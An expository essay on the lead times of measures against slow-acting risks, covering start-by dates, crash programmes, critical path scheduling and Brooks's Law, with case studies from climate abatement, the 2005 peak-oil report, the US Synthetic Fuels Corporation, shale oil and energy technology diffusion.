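# Lead Times of Measures Against Slow-Acting Risks, and Whether Crash Programmes Can Shorten Them

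## What lead time is and why it can force an early start

The lead time of a measure against a danger is the time from the decision to pursue it until it has a major effect on the danger. Lead times matter most for slow-acting risks, such as the thinning of the ozone layer or the depletion of oil fields, which build up or approach over years or decades and so leave time to act before the main harm. A mitigation measure is any technology, rule or practice that reduces the harm or makes it less likely, and many are as slow as the dangers themselves. If a measure's lead time is longer than the time that would remain once the danger was certain, people have to start before they can be sure that the danger is real.

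Having to start early is awkward for a government or a company, because the early start may turn out to have been unnecessary. Governments and companies have faced this problem with energy supply, the ozone layer, weapons and materials in wartime, vaccines, encryption and, more recently, AI. The alternative is to wait and then hurry, but whether hurrying works depends on which stages of the lead time take the longest.

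Lead time has three parts. Development is the work of making the measure function at all, deployment is its spread into wide use, and response lag is the time the threatened system then takes to react. For a new kind of low-carbon power station, engineers first spend years on prototypes. Utilities then build the stations, mostly as older plants wear out, a gradual replacement that economists call stock turnover. The atmosphere then takes time to respond, and this time varies enormously with the gas. *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (IPCC, 1997), a technical paper from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives figures for this lag. The concentration of fine particles in the air adjusts within days or weeks of a change in emissions, methane takes decades or less, and nitrous oxide has a lifetime of 100 to 150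 years. More funding cannot shorten the lifetime of nitrous oxide.

What counts as a "major effect" is partly a matter of judgement. A measure that has reached a third of its eventual users already does some good, so lead time is better read as a rough estimate of when protection becomes substantial.

### The start-by date

The start-by date is the latest date on which work can begin and still take effect in time. It comes from a subtraction:

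start-by date = date of harm − (development + deployment + response lag)

Suppose planners expect harm 30 years from now, and the measure needs 8 years of development, 15 of deployment and 5 of response. The lead time is 28 years, so work must start within 2 years. The table shows variations on this example.

| Case | Date of harm | Development | Deployment | Response lag | Start-by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
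| First estimate | year 30 | 8 | 15 | 5 | year 2 |
| Harm comes sooner | year 20 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 years ago |
| Extra money speeds deployment | year 30 | 8 | 9 | 5 | year 8 |
| Both changes | year 20 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 years ago |

If the harm may come in year 20, planners are already eight years late in starting, although nothing has visibly gone wrong. Spending more money to cut deployment from 15 years to 9 moves the latest start date for harm in year 30 only from year 2 to year 8, because the other 13 years of lead time stay the same. For harm in year 20, planners would still be two years late. Robert Hirsch and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to world oil supply in a 2005 report.

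### Crash programmes

A crash programme is an urgent effort that accepts extra cost and waste to finish sooner. This use of "crash" goes back to the crash dive of the 1920s, in which a submarine crew submerged in an emergency by shortening or skipping the normal procedure. It entered military procurement with radar. By late 1940 the laboratories of the US Army Signal Corps had built eighteen sets of a radar called the SCR-268 on a "crash" basis, outside the usual purchasing channels. From 1941 the armed services placed "crash production" orders for hand-built sets with the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 1944 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that organised American wartime research, had made "crash procurement" an administrative category, also known as the Red Ticket Program. It covered small batches of urgently needed equipment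 that could reach the field months before a manufacturer's production line started.

In this first sense, a crash order produced a few sets sooner but did not change the date of mass production. The term later came to include whole programmes of research and construction.

A manager who wants to finish sooner has two methods. One is to add resources, such as more workers, more machines or longer shifts. Each step then takes less time but the order stays the same, and the cost is mostly money. The other is fast-tracking, which means doing steps at the same time that would normally follow one another. In the invented example, a company might start building factories four years before development ends. The lead time then falls from 28 years to 24 and the start-by date moves to year 6, even if no step becomes faster. But if the design changes during the last four years of development, some of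 the factories may be useless. Crash programmes often use both methods at once.

### Steps that resist money

Extra resources bring a project's end date forward only if they go to the steps that determine that date. The standard tool for finding those steps is the critical path method, which began with an exploratory scheduling project at the chemical company DuPont in December 1956 (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989, *The origins of CPM*). Kelley and Walker (1959) describe the method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*. The planner lists every job in a project, how long it takes, and which jobs must finish before it can begin. The planner then works forward from the start to find the earliest time each job can begin, since a job must wait for the last of its predecessors to finish. Next, the planner works backward from the completion date to find the latest time each job can finish.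 Subtracting the job's duration from that time gives its "latest start time", which is the start-by date for that job.

Some jobs have slack, meaning they can be delayed a little without delaying the whole project. A job is critical if the time available for it exactly equals its duration, so any delay in it delays the project. At least one unbroken chain of critical jobs, called a critical path, runs from the beginning of the project to the end. Speeding up a job that is not on a critical path does not make the project finish sooner.

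Kelley and Walker tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of engineers broke down into 393 jobs. Only about 10% were critical. By the team's calculation, the company could take two months off the authorised duration at no extra cost, and another two months for a 1% rise in direct costs. Kelley and Walker wrote that a manager without this analysis would first protest that saving four months was impossible, then quote many times the current estimate and launch an "across-the-board" crash programme. DuPont did not run the construction from the team's schedule, so the savings remained estimates. The method did change practice at DuPont's works in Louisville, where each overhaul halted production. The average shutdown there fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis, and Kelley and Walker expected that expediting the critical jobs would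 reduce it to 78.

Extra spending can shorten a project only so far. Kelley and Walker gave each job a "normal" duration, at which it costs least, and a "crash" duration, the shortest possible at any cost. As a manager shortens the critical jobs, other chains of jobs lose their slack and become critical too. Saving each further week then means expediting more jobs, so it costs more. A shortage of labour can also limit the gains. One schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to those 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

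Kelley and Walker pointed out a further problem in PERT, a parallel system that a US Navy team had devised for the Polaris missile programme. Using the expected time for each job makes the computed dates too early. Suppose two jobs must both finish before a third can begin, and each is equally likely to take 6 years or 10. Each takes 8 years on average, but the third job can start after 6 years only if both go well, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it starts after 10 years, so the average wait is 9 years. A start-by date based on average durations will therefore tend to be too late when several uncertain pieces of work must all finish before the next can begin.

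In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about software projects, Brooks (1975) argued against measuring work in man-months, which treats three people working for four months as the same as twelve people working for one. People and months are interchangeable in reaping wheat, where workers can divide the field and don't need to talk to each other. Adding people doesn't save any time when each step depends on the one before. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which lasts nine months however many women take part. Most large projects fall somewhere in between. New people need training, which takes up the time of those who already know the work, and they need to coordinate. If every pair in a group of *n* people has to coordinate separately, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three people have three links and six people have fifteen.

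Brooks's Law, which Brooks said was "oversimplifying outrageously", is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In his example, three people are to finish a job of 12 man-months in four months, but they take two months to reach the first month's milestone. Nine man-months of work remain and two months are left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them. At the end of that month more than seven man-months of work remain, because someone also has to divide the job again and some finished work is lost when that happens. Five trained people cannot do that much in one month, so the product is as late as if nobody had joined.

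The evidence for the law is one manager's experience and a piece of arithmetic. The law concerns people added late, so it does not show that starting with a large team is a mistake. There is a stronger case for the more general point that the number of months a project needs depends on its sequential constraints, while the number of people it can use depends on how many independent subtasks it has. A project's serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another, and it also figures in arguments over when to start AI safety research.

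### The case for waiting, and a reply

Even planners who know the lead time may have good reasons to wait. They will know more about the danger later and may find that a costly early effort would have been unnecessary. The technology may also be cheaper by then. Finally, a future cost requires less money today than the same cost paid now, because money set aside for it earns a return. If removing a tonne of carbon costs $100 in any year and capital earns 5% a year, $31 invested now will pay for the removal in 24 years. Economists mark down future costs by a yearly rate called the discount rate.

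Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds made an influential case of this kind about carbon dioxide in *Nature* in 1996. They asked how emissions could develop if the concentration of the gas were eventually to settle at a chosen level, such as 550 parts per million (ppm). The concentration was about 280 ppm before industrialisation and near 360 ppm in the mid-1990s. In earlier IPCC paths to 550 ppm, emissions peaked below 9 billion tonnes of carbon a year around 2060, whereas in IS92a, a business-as-usual scenario, they passed 10 billion tonnes by 2020. Wigley's team drew paths that followed IS92a at first, until 2000 or later depending on the target, and then turned down more steeply.

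Such paths can reach the same concentration because the final level depends mainly on total emissions over the long run and only weakly on their timing. The IPCC calculated that the late-turning path to 550 ppm even allowed more carbon to be emitted by 2100, 990 billion tonnes against 870 billion. At 450 ppm the difference was slight, 650 billion against 630 billion. The economic argument for a gradual start was that it avoids scrapping power stations and other equipment early, and delays the steep cuts until alternatives cost less and discounting has reduced the expense in present-value terms. The IPCC reported modelling studies in which modest early reductions followed by sharper ones cost less than large immediate cuts.

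Those studies made assumptions that favour waiting. They compared the costs of cutting emissions but ignored differences in climate damage between paths. Technology in the models improved at the same rate whether or not governments limited emissions, and the studies did not explicitly analyse uncertainty about the target. The IPCC also insisted that a gradual path was not a "wait and see" strategy, because new equipment would still have to emit less carbon than it otherwise would, and new energy sources take many years to reach the market.

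The reply came a year later, also in *Nature*. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, accepted that nobody would soon know which concentration was dangerous, and asked what the cheapest policy would be in the meantime. Their model, DIAM, finds the path of emission cuts that keeps the concentration below a ceiling at the lowest expected cost. Its novelty lay in the treatment of inertia. In any year, the cost of abatement is proportional to

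*x*² + *D*²*A*²

where *x* is the fraction of emissions cut, *A* is the change in that fraction since the year before, and *D* is a time in years that expresses how slowly the energy system changes. The first term is the lasting cost of running a cleaner system and the second is the cost of changing over. With *D* at 50 years, raising the cut by one percentage point a year costs as much, in that year, as maintaining a cut of 50%. Haste is expensive in this formula. If a society makes a given change at a steady pace, doing it in half the time doubles the total cost of changing over, before discounting.

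Earlier models had in effect set *D* at about 20 years, a fair average for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years more realistic, because buildings and cities last longer and because new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their potential. They ran the model with *D* at 20 and 50 years and with discount rates of 3% and 5%, and assumed that technology costs fell by 1% a year regardless of policy. In the cases where the ceiling was uncertain, 450, 550 and 650 ppm were equally likely.

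| What policymakers know about the ceiling | Cheapest cut in 2020 | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| It is 450 ppm | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| It is 550 ppm | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| It is 450, 550 or 650 ppm, and they learn which in 2020 | 9–14% | not given |
| The same, but they learn in 2035 (one run, *D* = 50, discount rate 3%) | 21% | not given |

In the two middle rows, the average ceiling is 550 ppm, yet uncertainty at least doubles the best early effort. This is because cutting too little early on is a more expensive mistake than cutting too much. If the ceiling turns out to be 650 ppm, the early cuts were partly wasted, but they were modest. If it turns out to be 450 ppm after years of delay, society has to make the whole change in a short period, at a much higher cost. Better information may therefore arrive too late to use cheaply, which weakens the case for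 waiting for it. The result also held under a different cost formula, which gave cuts of 6–15% under uncertainty against 2–4% for a known ceiling of 550 ppm.

This conclusion depends on the equal odds, which Ha-Duong and colleagues assumed and did not estimate. Someone who thought a 450 ppm ceiling very unlikely would find much less reason to hurry. If the ceiling is known to be 550 ppm, their model supports Wigley, Richels and Edmonds: the best early cut is small, and two decades of delay cost little. The disagreement is about whether a tight limit is a serious possibility and how slowly the energy system can change. Under business as usual, the concentration would pass 450 ppm around 2030, well within 50 years of the paper, and 550 ppm only around 2065. Delay was expensive when the deadline fell within the time the energy system needs to change. This is the start-by rule with a rising cost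 in place of a cut-off date.

In *Technological change and the timing of mitigation measures*, Grübler and Messner (1998) distinguished the timing of emission cuts from the timing of technology development. When their energy model used a 7% discount rate and technology that never improved, its near-term emissions almost exactly matched those in the 1996 paper. Lower discount rates, or technology that improved with use, reduced early emissions somewhat. They still rejected "business as usual" even for the short term. They argued that cheaper technology comes from research, demonstration plants and early investment, and that it can take many decades to get from research to wide use. On this view, large emission cuts can wait only if development starts at once. The IPCC similarly judged in its paper that stronger research and development would cost little compared with the possible cost of rapid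 cuts, and would be a good investment across a wide range of outcomes.

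## Replacing oil before production peaks

An oil field's annual output usually rises to a peak, then starts to decline, often with about half of its recoverable oil still in the ground. In the early 2000s, a number of geologists expected world production of conventional oil, the light kind that flows easily from a well, to peak within a few years. The main worry was that supply would start to shrink while cars, trucks, ships and aircraft had no other fuel, rather than that oil would run out. In *Peaking of World Oil Production*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling (2005) asked how long before the peak the world would have to start preparing.

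Nobody knew when the peak would come. Of the twelve forecasts in the report, five put it no later than about 2010. Shell expected it in 2025 or later, and one energy economist foresaw no peak. Two scenarios from the US Energy Information Administration differed by 21 years, although both assumed 3,003 billion barrels of recoverable oil and demand growth of 2% a year. The peak came in 2016 if production fell gradually afterwards, and in 2037 if it fell steeply. Measures with a lead time of 20 years would therefore have had to start by 1996 in the first scenario and by 2017 in the second. Hirsch and colleagues thought 2016 more credible, because production in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii had fallen after 1970 about as gradually as it had risen.

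### How fast the fleet changes

Transport accounted for two thirds of American oil use, so one obvious measure was more efficient vehicles. But these save oil only once people own them, and owners replace their vehicles slowly.

| US fleet | Number | Median lifetime | Time to replace half | Cost of replacing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 130 million | 17 years | 10–15 years | $1.3 trillion |
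| Vans, pick-ups and SUVs | 80 million | 16 years | 9–14 years | $1 trillion |
| Heavy trucks and buses | 7 million | 28 years | 15–20 years | $1.5 trillion |
| Airliners | 8,500 | 22 years | 15–20 years | $250 billion |

The estimate for cars looks cautious given the sales figures in the same report. Americans were buying 8.5 million new cars a year, enough to make up half of a fleet of 130 million in under eight years. Still, if half the cars went 40% further on each gallon, roughly the gain from hybrid engines, the fleet would burn only about 14% less fuel. That would save 0.7 million barrels a day in a country that used almost 20 million.

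Deployment accounted for most of the delay in the fuel-economy standards of the 1970s. Congress passed the standards about two years after Arab producers imposed their oil embargo in the autumn of 1973. Preparation took about three more years, and the first requirements applied from 1978. The full requirements applied from 1985, and the average car on the road did not become much more efficient until the mid-to-late 1980s, more than ten years after the embargo. Paying people to scrap their cars early could in principle have sped up deployment, but Hirsch and colleagues could not conceive of any affordable crash programme that would do so.

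### The five wedges

Since efficiency would come too slowly, most of the effort had to go into other liquid fuels. The report models each measure as a "delayed wedge". The measure has no effect for the first few years, while companies plan plants or retool factories, and then its contribution grows by the same amount every year. This is a simplification, since new energy technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then faster, before levelling off.

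A measure qualified if it could save or produce millions of barrels of liquid fuel a day, using technology that was already commercial or nearly so. For a fuel, this meant that at least one plant had produced more than 10,000 barrels a day for two years or longer, at under $50 a barrel. Five measures qualified. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

| Measure | Years before first effect | Contribution ten years after that (million barrels a day) | Contribution ten years after the decision (million barrels a day) |
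|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil and oil sands (tar-like oil, mainly in Canada and Venezuela) | 3 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Liquid fuel from coal | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| More efficient vehicles | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Enhanced recovery (injecting carbon dioxide into ageing fields) | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Liquid fuel from natural gas | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Total | | 21 | 13.6 |

Hirsch and colleagues put the total after ten years at 15 to 20 million barrels a day, more than their own wedges add up to. The wedges do not reach 20 million until year 13.

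The report's estimate for fuel made from coal is based on a real crash programme. After the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, the South African company Sasol built its third coal-to-fuel plant in just over three years, and the plant reached full output almost at once. But Sasol Three was nearly a copy of Sasol Two, built on the same site by an experienced workforce, with no delay for site selection or environmental review. For the world as a whole, the report therefore assumed that the first plants would take four years and that five more would follow each year, each producing 100,000 barrels a day.

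The evidence for the largest wedge, heavy oil, is much weaker. Canada and Venezuela had plans or prospects for about 8 million barrels a day of additional heavy oil by 2030, roughly 25 years after the report. The report assumed that a crash programme could achieve this within ten years of first production. The World Energy Council, whose figures the report used, instead expected "a long, slow growth over several decades". For fuel made from natural gas, the report likewise took an ordinary ten-year forecast and halved the time. The report therefore can't be used to estimate how far a crash programme shortens lead times, because it assumed the shortening.

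It also assumed that every government and company would approve every project overnight, which Hirsch and colleagues called "obviously optimistic". Under American planning procedures, they thought a single large coal-to-liquids plant could easily take more than a decade to build, and they saw almost no chance of completing 25 to 50 of them with the first running within three years. More money would not have sped up permits much. Congress and the states would have had to change the law, as Congress did for the Alaska oil pipeline after the 1973 embargo, by a one-vote margin in the Senate.

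The rule about ready technology excluded many alternatives to oil. Nuclear, wind and solar power produce electricity, which few vehicles could use. Electric cars had failed in the 1990s because their batteries weren't good enough, and hydrogen cars needed inventions that nobody could schedule. Fuel from crops depended on subsidies. The United States had enormous deposits of shale oil, but no process was ready for use. The report said, however, that a major research effort, if it began soon, might make shale or crops useful in time for a later peak.

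### Three starting dates

For its scenarios, the report set the peak at 100 million barrels a day, against actual production of 82 million at the time. Before the peak, demand and supply grow together at 2% a year. Afterwards demand keeps growing at 2% while conventional supply falls by 2%. The gap *t* years after the peak, in millions of barrels a day, is then

100 × (1.02ᵗ − 0.98ᵗ)

After ten years the gap is 122 minus 82, or about 40. The table compares, in rounded figures, the gap with what the wedges deliver for each starting date.

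| | 10 years after the peak | 20 years after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without a programme | 40 | 82 |
| Programme begins at the peak | delivers 14, leaves 27 | delivers 35, leaves 47 |
| Programme begins 10 years earlier | delivers 35, leaves 6 | delivers 56, leaves 26 |
| Programme begins 20 years earlier | delivers 56, leaves no gap | delivers 77, leaves 5 |

If the programme starts at the peak, it covers about a third of the gap after ten years, or at most half using the report's more generous figure of 15 to 20 million barrels a day. The shortage keeps growing because the gap widens faster than the programme's contribution grows. If the programme starts ten years before the peak, a shortage appears about seven years after it. The report says "roughly a decade", which is close enough given how rough these estimates are.

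The report concludes that starting 20 years ahead, as in the third scenario, "appears to offer the possibility" of avoiding a shortage. This is roughly right, because supply in the wedge figures keeps up with demand for 17 years and then falls only slightly short. Oil left in the ground thanks to the early substitutes could probably cover the difference.

However, the result depends on the wedges growing in a straight line for 40 years. By then, heavy oil would be supplying about 30 million extra barrels a day, about twenty times what Canada and Venezuela produced when the report appeared, and 180 coal-to-liquids plants would be running. Hirsch and colleagues warned that the straight lines become less realistic with time. If growth stopped 30 years after the start, a shortage would begin about 14 years after the peak. The result depends just as much on the rate of decline. Other analysts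 had projected declines of 3% to 8% a year, and at 5% even the early programme falls behind in year 9. The report therefore makes a strong case that starting at the peak is too late, but a weaker case that starting 20 years before it is early enough.

### Prices and the two kinds of mistake

The assumption about demand, by contrast, overstates the shortage. Demand in the scenarios grows at 2% a year even when there isn't enough oil to meet it, whereas in reality the price would rise and people would buy less. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledged leaving this out. If demand stayed at 100 million barrels a day after the peak, a programme that began at the peak would leave a shortage of 5 million barrels a day after ten years, instead of 27 million, and would close it by about year 18.

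They answered that falling demand is no solution if people use less oil because they have lost their jobs. Oil shocks had preceded most American recessions since 1969, and they estimated that doubling the oil price would lower US output by one percentage point. They had a point, but it doesn't apply to all reductions in demand, since a driver who switches to a smaller car loses much less than one who can no longer get to work.

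In 2026 the world had a severe oil shortage caused by war, not depletion. Fighting in the Middle East cut shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. According to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency put second-quarter demand 5 million barrels a day below its level a year earlier. Demand fell partly because prices were high and partly because refined products and petroleum gas from the Gulf did not arrive, which hit chemical makers hardest. Demand can therefore fall by almost 5% within months, but part of this fall came from people going without oil.

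In their 2005 report, Hirsch and colleagues argued that governments should begin preparing well before the peak. A crash programme started decades too early would waste a lot of money, but they judged it far worse to wait when the peak was close, because the whole economy would then suffer for years. *Peaking Oil Production*, the version of the argument published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, called the cost of starting too early a "relatively modest misallocation of resources". It also argued that private companies would not begin the work unaided, because it had to start a decade or more before market signals became obvious.

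When to start depends on the odds of an early peak as well as on the unequal losses. If an unnecessary programme would waste *C* and a late start would cost *L*, an early start is worthwhile when the probability of an early peak is greater than *C*/*L*. The report estimated that all oil disruptions since the early 1970s had cost the United States about $4 trillion, and suggested that a peak could cost as much again. It gave no comparable figure for an unnecessary programme. If that figure were $1 trillion, an early start would make sense at any probability above 25%. If it were $3 trillion, which is not absurd for an undertaking that the report expected to cost "literally trillions of dollars", the probability would have to exceed 75%. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade had derived a similar asymmetry for carbon emissions from explicit costs and odds, but for oil it remained a judgement.

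### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The United States had already tried a crash programme for substitute fuels. In 1980, after the second oil shock in six years, Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to finance plants that would make liquid fuel and gas from coal and oil shale. *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980) quotes the act as calling for at least 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The planned budget was $88 billion, of which slightly less than $20 billion was available immediately.

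Political competition, rather than engineers' schedules, produced these numbers. Breetz (2013) traced them through presidential archives and about 90 interviews in *Fueled by Crisis*, a study of three American alternative-fuel programmes. In early 1979 a committee of the House of Representatives proposed a $2 billion plan. The full House passed one for $3 billion, and a Senate committee began to consider $5 billion. In July President Carter announced $88 billion, based on a plan that White House and Treasury staff had drafted in haste. Neither the oil industry nor environmental groups wanted it, and the coal industry supported it only reluctantly. Breetz calls this "bidding up", a process in which the president and Congress compete to look decisive during a crisis and the targets grow beyond what anyone could build. It happened again in 2007, when Congress required 16 billion gallons a year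 of fuel from woody plant matter by 2022, a quantity that experts considered impossible.

The economist Hans Landsberg described what the first target involved in *The Death of Synfuels* (Resources, 1986). A plant producing 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5 to $4.5 billion, consume 7 million tons of coal a year and employ perhaps 4,000 people. The country needed ten of these plants within seven years and had never built one. Ten would have cost $35 to $45 billion, well within the planned budget, so money was not the obstacle. The Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987, at most 12% of the target, would be a major achievement.

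Progress was slower still. According to Resources' *Synfuels*, only two large plants were under construction at the start of 1983, and both had begun with government help before the Corporation existed. One in North Dakota was to turn coal into gas equivalent to 22,000 barrels of oil a day, and one in Colorado was to produce 10,000 barrels a day from shale. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*, an official review from shortly afterwards, lists Corporation contracts for only two projects, together meant to produce 9,500 barrels a day, about 2% of the 1987 goal.

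Oil prices began to fall in mid-1982, and companies withdrew from one project after another. The North Dakota plant worked and reached commercial production in late 1984, but its private owners abandoned it as unprofitable, leaving the Department of Energy with the plant and a $1.5 billion loan guarantee. The Colorado plant had technical problems. A California plant that turned coal into gas to generate electricity did well, with the help of a $120 million price guarantee from the Corporation. Congress cut the Corporation's spending authority by nearly half in 1984, and in December 1985 President Reagan signed a bill to close the Corporation by April 1986.

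The government never spent most of the $88 billion Congress had planned, so the mistake of starting early cost much less than it could have. Price guarantees cost the government nothing unless a plant produces fuel, so the serious losses came from loans.

The impossible schedule and the fall in oil prices both contributed to the failure. The programme would have missed its 1987 target at any oil price. South Africa, responding to the same shock, finished Sasol Three on time because it was repeating a design that worked, whereas the Corporation had to order commercial production before anyone had tested the processes at that scale. Landsberg thought that the main goal should have been to gather information, and that the production target distorted the effort. But without the price collapse, the United States might have kept a small working industry and expanded it. Hirsch and colleagues remarked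 that the synthetic-fuel efforts might have looked prescient if oil had stayed expensive. Companies also dropped their large research projects on oil shale in the 1980s, which is partly why the technology was still not ready in 2005.

### The oil that came instead

The phrase "shale oil" has two meanings. In the 2005 report, it means oil made by heating rock rich in kerogen, a solid that would turn into oil over geological time. That industry never grew large. The shale oil that transformed the market is ordinary liquid petroleum in rock so dense that the oil barely flows. Companies release it by drilling sideways through the rock and cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid, a technique called hydraulic fracturing.

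Hirsch and colleagues knew both techniques and listed them among the ways of getting more from existing fields. But they made no wedge for them. They even pointed to the arrival of economical horizontal drilling in the 1980s and 1990s as evidence that better technology would not reverse a decline, since American production had kept falling all the same. Within a few years it turned around. EIA statistics put US crude oil production at about 5 million barrels a day in 2008, and then as follows:

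| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million barrels a day | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 12.3 |

Nearly all of the increase came from shale. Production dipped during the pandemic and passed 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Natural gas production had begun rising again even earlier. The 2005 report devoted a chapter to the apparently permanent decline of North American gas, as a warning against optimism. In 1999, optimists had forecast that US gas production would be 27 trillion cubic feet in 2020. Because of shale, it was more than 33 trillion.

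American production grew quickly from 2010 to 2019, by an average of about 0.75 million barrels a day each year, but slightly more slowly than the heavy-oil wedge, which grows by 0.8 million. The report was therefore roughly right about how quickly one large new source of oil can expand, though wrong about which source. The growth happened without a crash programme. Oil at around $100 a barrel between 2011 and 2014 was enough incentive, and a shale well takes months to drill and complete, whereas a coal-to-liquids plant takes years to build.

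The development stage had lasted decades. Oil companies first used hydraulic fracturing commercially in 1949. The federal government began a research programme on gas in eastern shales in 1976, and Congress added a tax credit for unconventional gas in 1980. Mitchell Energy, a Texas company, drilled its first well in the Barnett shale in 1981 but did not find a cheap fracturing fluid that made such wells profitable until about 1998. In the early 2000s companies combined this method with horizontal drilling, but they did not apply the combination to oil on a large scale until late in that decade. How much credit the government deserves is disputed, but the energy crises of the 1970s did prompt modest support for research that helped to change the oil market 30 years later. They also prompted a very large production programme that produced almost nothing.

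Forecasters now argue at least as much about a peak in demand as about one in supply. In 2024 all three scenarios in the IEA's yearly outlook had oil demand peaking before 2030. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reported that the agency had restored a scenario in which governments add no new policies and demand rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050. OPEC expected 123 million. Existing fields are still being depleted, however, and S&P Global reported an estimate in the IEA's 2025 outlook that the world would need new projects yielding 25 million barrels a day within ten years to keep the market in balance.

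The 2026 outlook, which followed the Hormuz crisis, projects oil demand of just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035 under governments' current intentions. In a further scenario, governments respond to the crisis by speeding up electrification and efficiency, and demand is 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, according to Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). Nine years of faster effort thus reduce 2035 demand by only about 4%, although the IEA's director called the energy world permanently changed. Electric vehicles, another option that the 2005 report left out as unready, displace more than 11 million barrels a day by 2035 in the same scenario, mostly because they were already spreading before the crisis.

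The forecast of the danger proved wrong after 2005. In its 2018 outlook the IEA dated the peak of conventional crude to 2008, within the range of the pessimists' predictions. But conventional production then fell by only a few per cent in a decade, instead of 2% every year, and shale and other sources more than made up for it. The claim that large substitutes take decades still holds, since shale oil and electric cars both took that long. Neither began as a response to a forecast peak, though, and nobody in 2005 could have counted on them. Their success is better evidence for Grübler and Messner's advice to start developing technology early, and to develop more of it than seems necessary, than for a crash programme built on whatever is ready.

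The outcome also casts doubt on the word "modest". If governments had followed the report in 2005, its wedges would have been supplying or saving almost 14 million barrels a day by 2015. Drivers would have paid less for fuel in the years of high prices before then. But in 2014 and 2015, a surplus of no more than about 2 million barrels a day was enough to halve the oil price. Many of the new plants would probably have closed, as the synthetic-fuel projects did in the 1980s, but after far more money had been spent on them.

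## Low-carbon energy, from invention to wide use

Most other energy technologies became important about as slowly as shale oil and electric cars did. Researchers have measured how long these technologies took to get from the laboratory to wide use, and have argued about whether governments can shorten that time.

### Measured durations

The formative phase of a technology is the period in which companies build it in small numbers, try out different designs and find their first customers. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) counts this phase from the first commercial unit that leads to a series until 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. By this definition, the formative phases of 16 energy technologies lasted 22 years on average. The table shows half of these technologies. The last column uses the earliest plausible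 start and the latest plausible end.

| Technology | Formative phase (years) | Longest estimate (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines | 85 | 168 |
| Electric bicycles | 35 | 114 |
| Cars | 23 | 82 |
| Compact fluorescent lamps | 20 | 27 |
| Wind power | 15 | 115 |
| Nuclear power | 13 | 22 |
| Jet aircraft | 7 | 40 |
| Catalytic cracking (an oil-refining process) | 4 | 5 |

The two figures for wind power are about 90 years apart because inventors were generating electricity from wind by 1887, but nobody sold series-produced turbines until 1977.

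Bento and Wilson expected a technology to get through this phase sooner if it could directly replace an existing one. A wind turbine, for example, feeds a grid that is already there, whereas the steam engine brought mines and factories a kind of energy they had never had. Five "ready substitutes" like the wind turbine averaged 17 years, and six technologies that needed new infrastructure or new habits averaged 31. The evidence is thin, because the difference is statistically significant only at the 80% confidence level and comes mostly from the steam engine. Without the steam engine's 85 years, the slower group's average falls to about 20. Unit size and initial cost had no clear effect on the length of the phase.

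Three of the shortest formative phases, those of catalytic cracking, jet aircraft and nuclear power, had links to the Second World War. Armed forces wanted these technologies urgently and cared little about price, and companies shared their patents. Bento and Wilson take this as a sign that extreme demand can shorten a formative phase. But they measure jet airliners only from 1952 and nuclear power only from 1954, after the wartime work. The measured phases are short partly because governments had already paid for the experiments.

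Other attempts to hurry failed. Besides the American synthetic-fuel programme, Bento and Wilson mention the breeder reactor, which was supposed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumed, and efforts in Germany and the Netherlands in the early 1980s to move quickly to very large wind turbines. The wind industry that lasted was Denmark's, where companies started with turbines of about 26 kilowatts, enough for a few houses, and enlarged them step by step.

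*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) followed 13 innovations over a longer period. It counts from the first laboratory test of a prototype to "widespread commercialisation", the year in which the number in use (or, for power stations, the installed capacity) reaches 20% of its peak. The quickest was the LCD television, at 20 years, and the slowest was the car in the United States, at 69. The table gives medians, so the stages do not add up exactly to the totals.

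| Type of innovation | Invention to first sale (years) | First sale to wide use (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for new markets (such as cars and video recorders) | 21 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| Replacement products (such as LCD televisions and energy-saving bulbs) | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| Electricity generation (gas turbines, wind, nuclear, solar) | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| All 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 |

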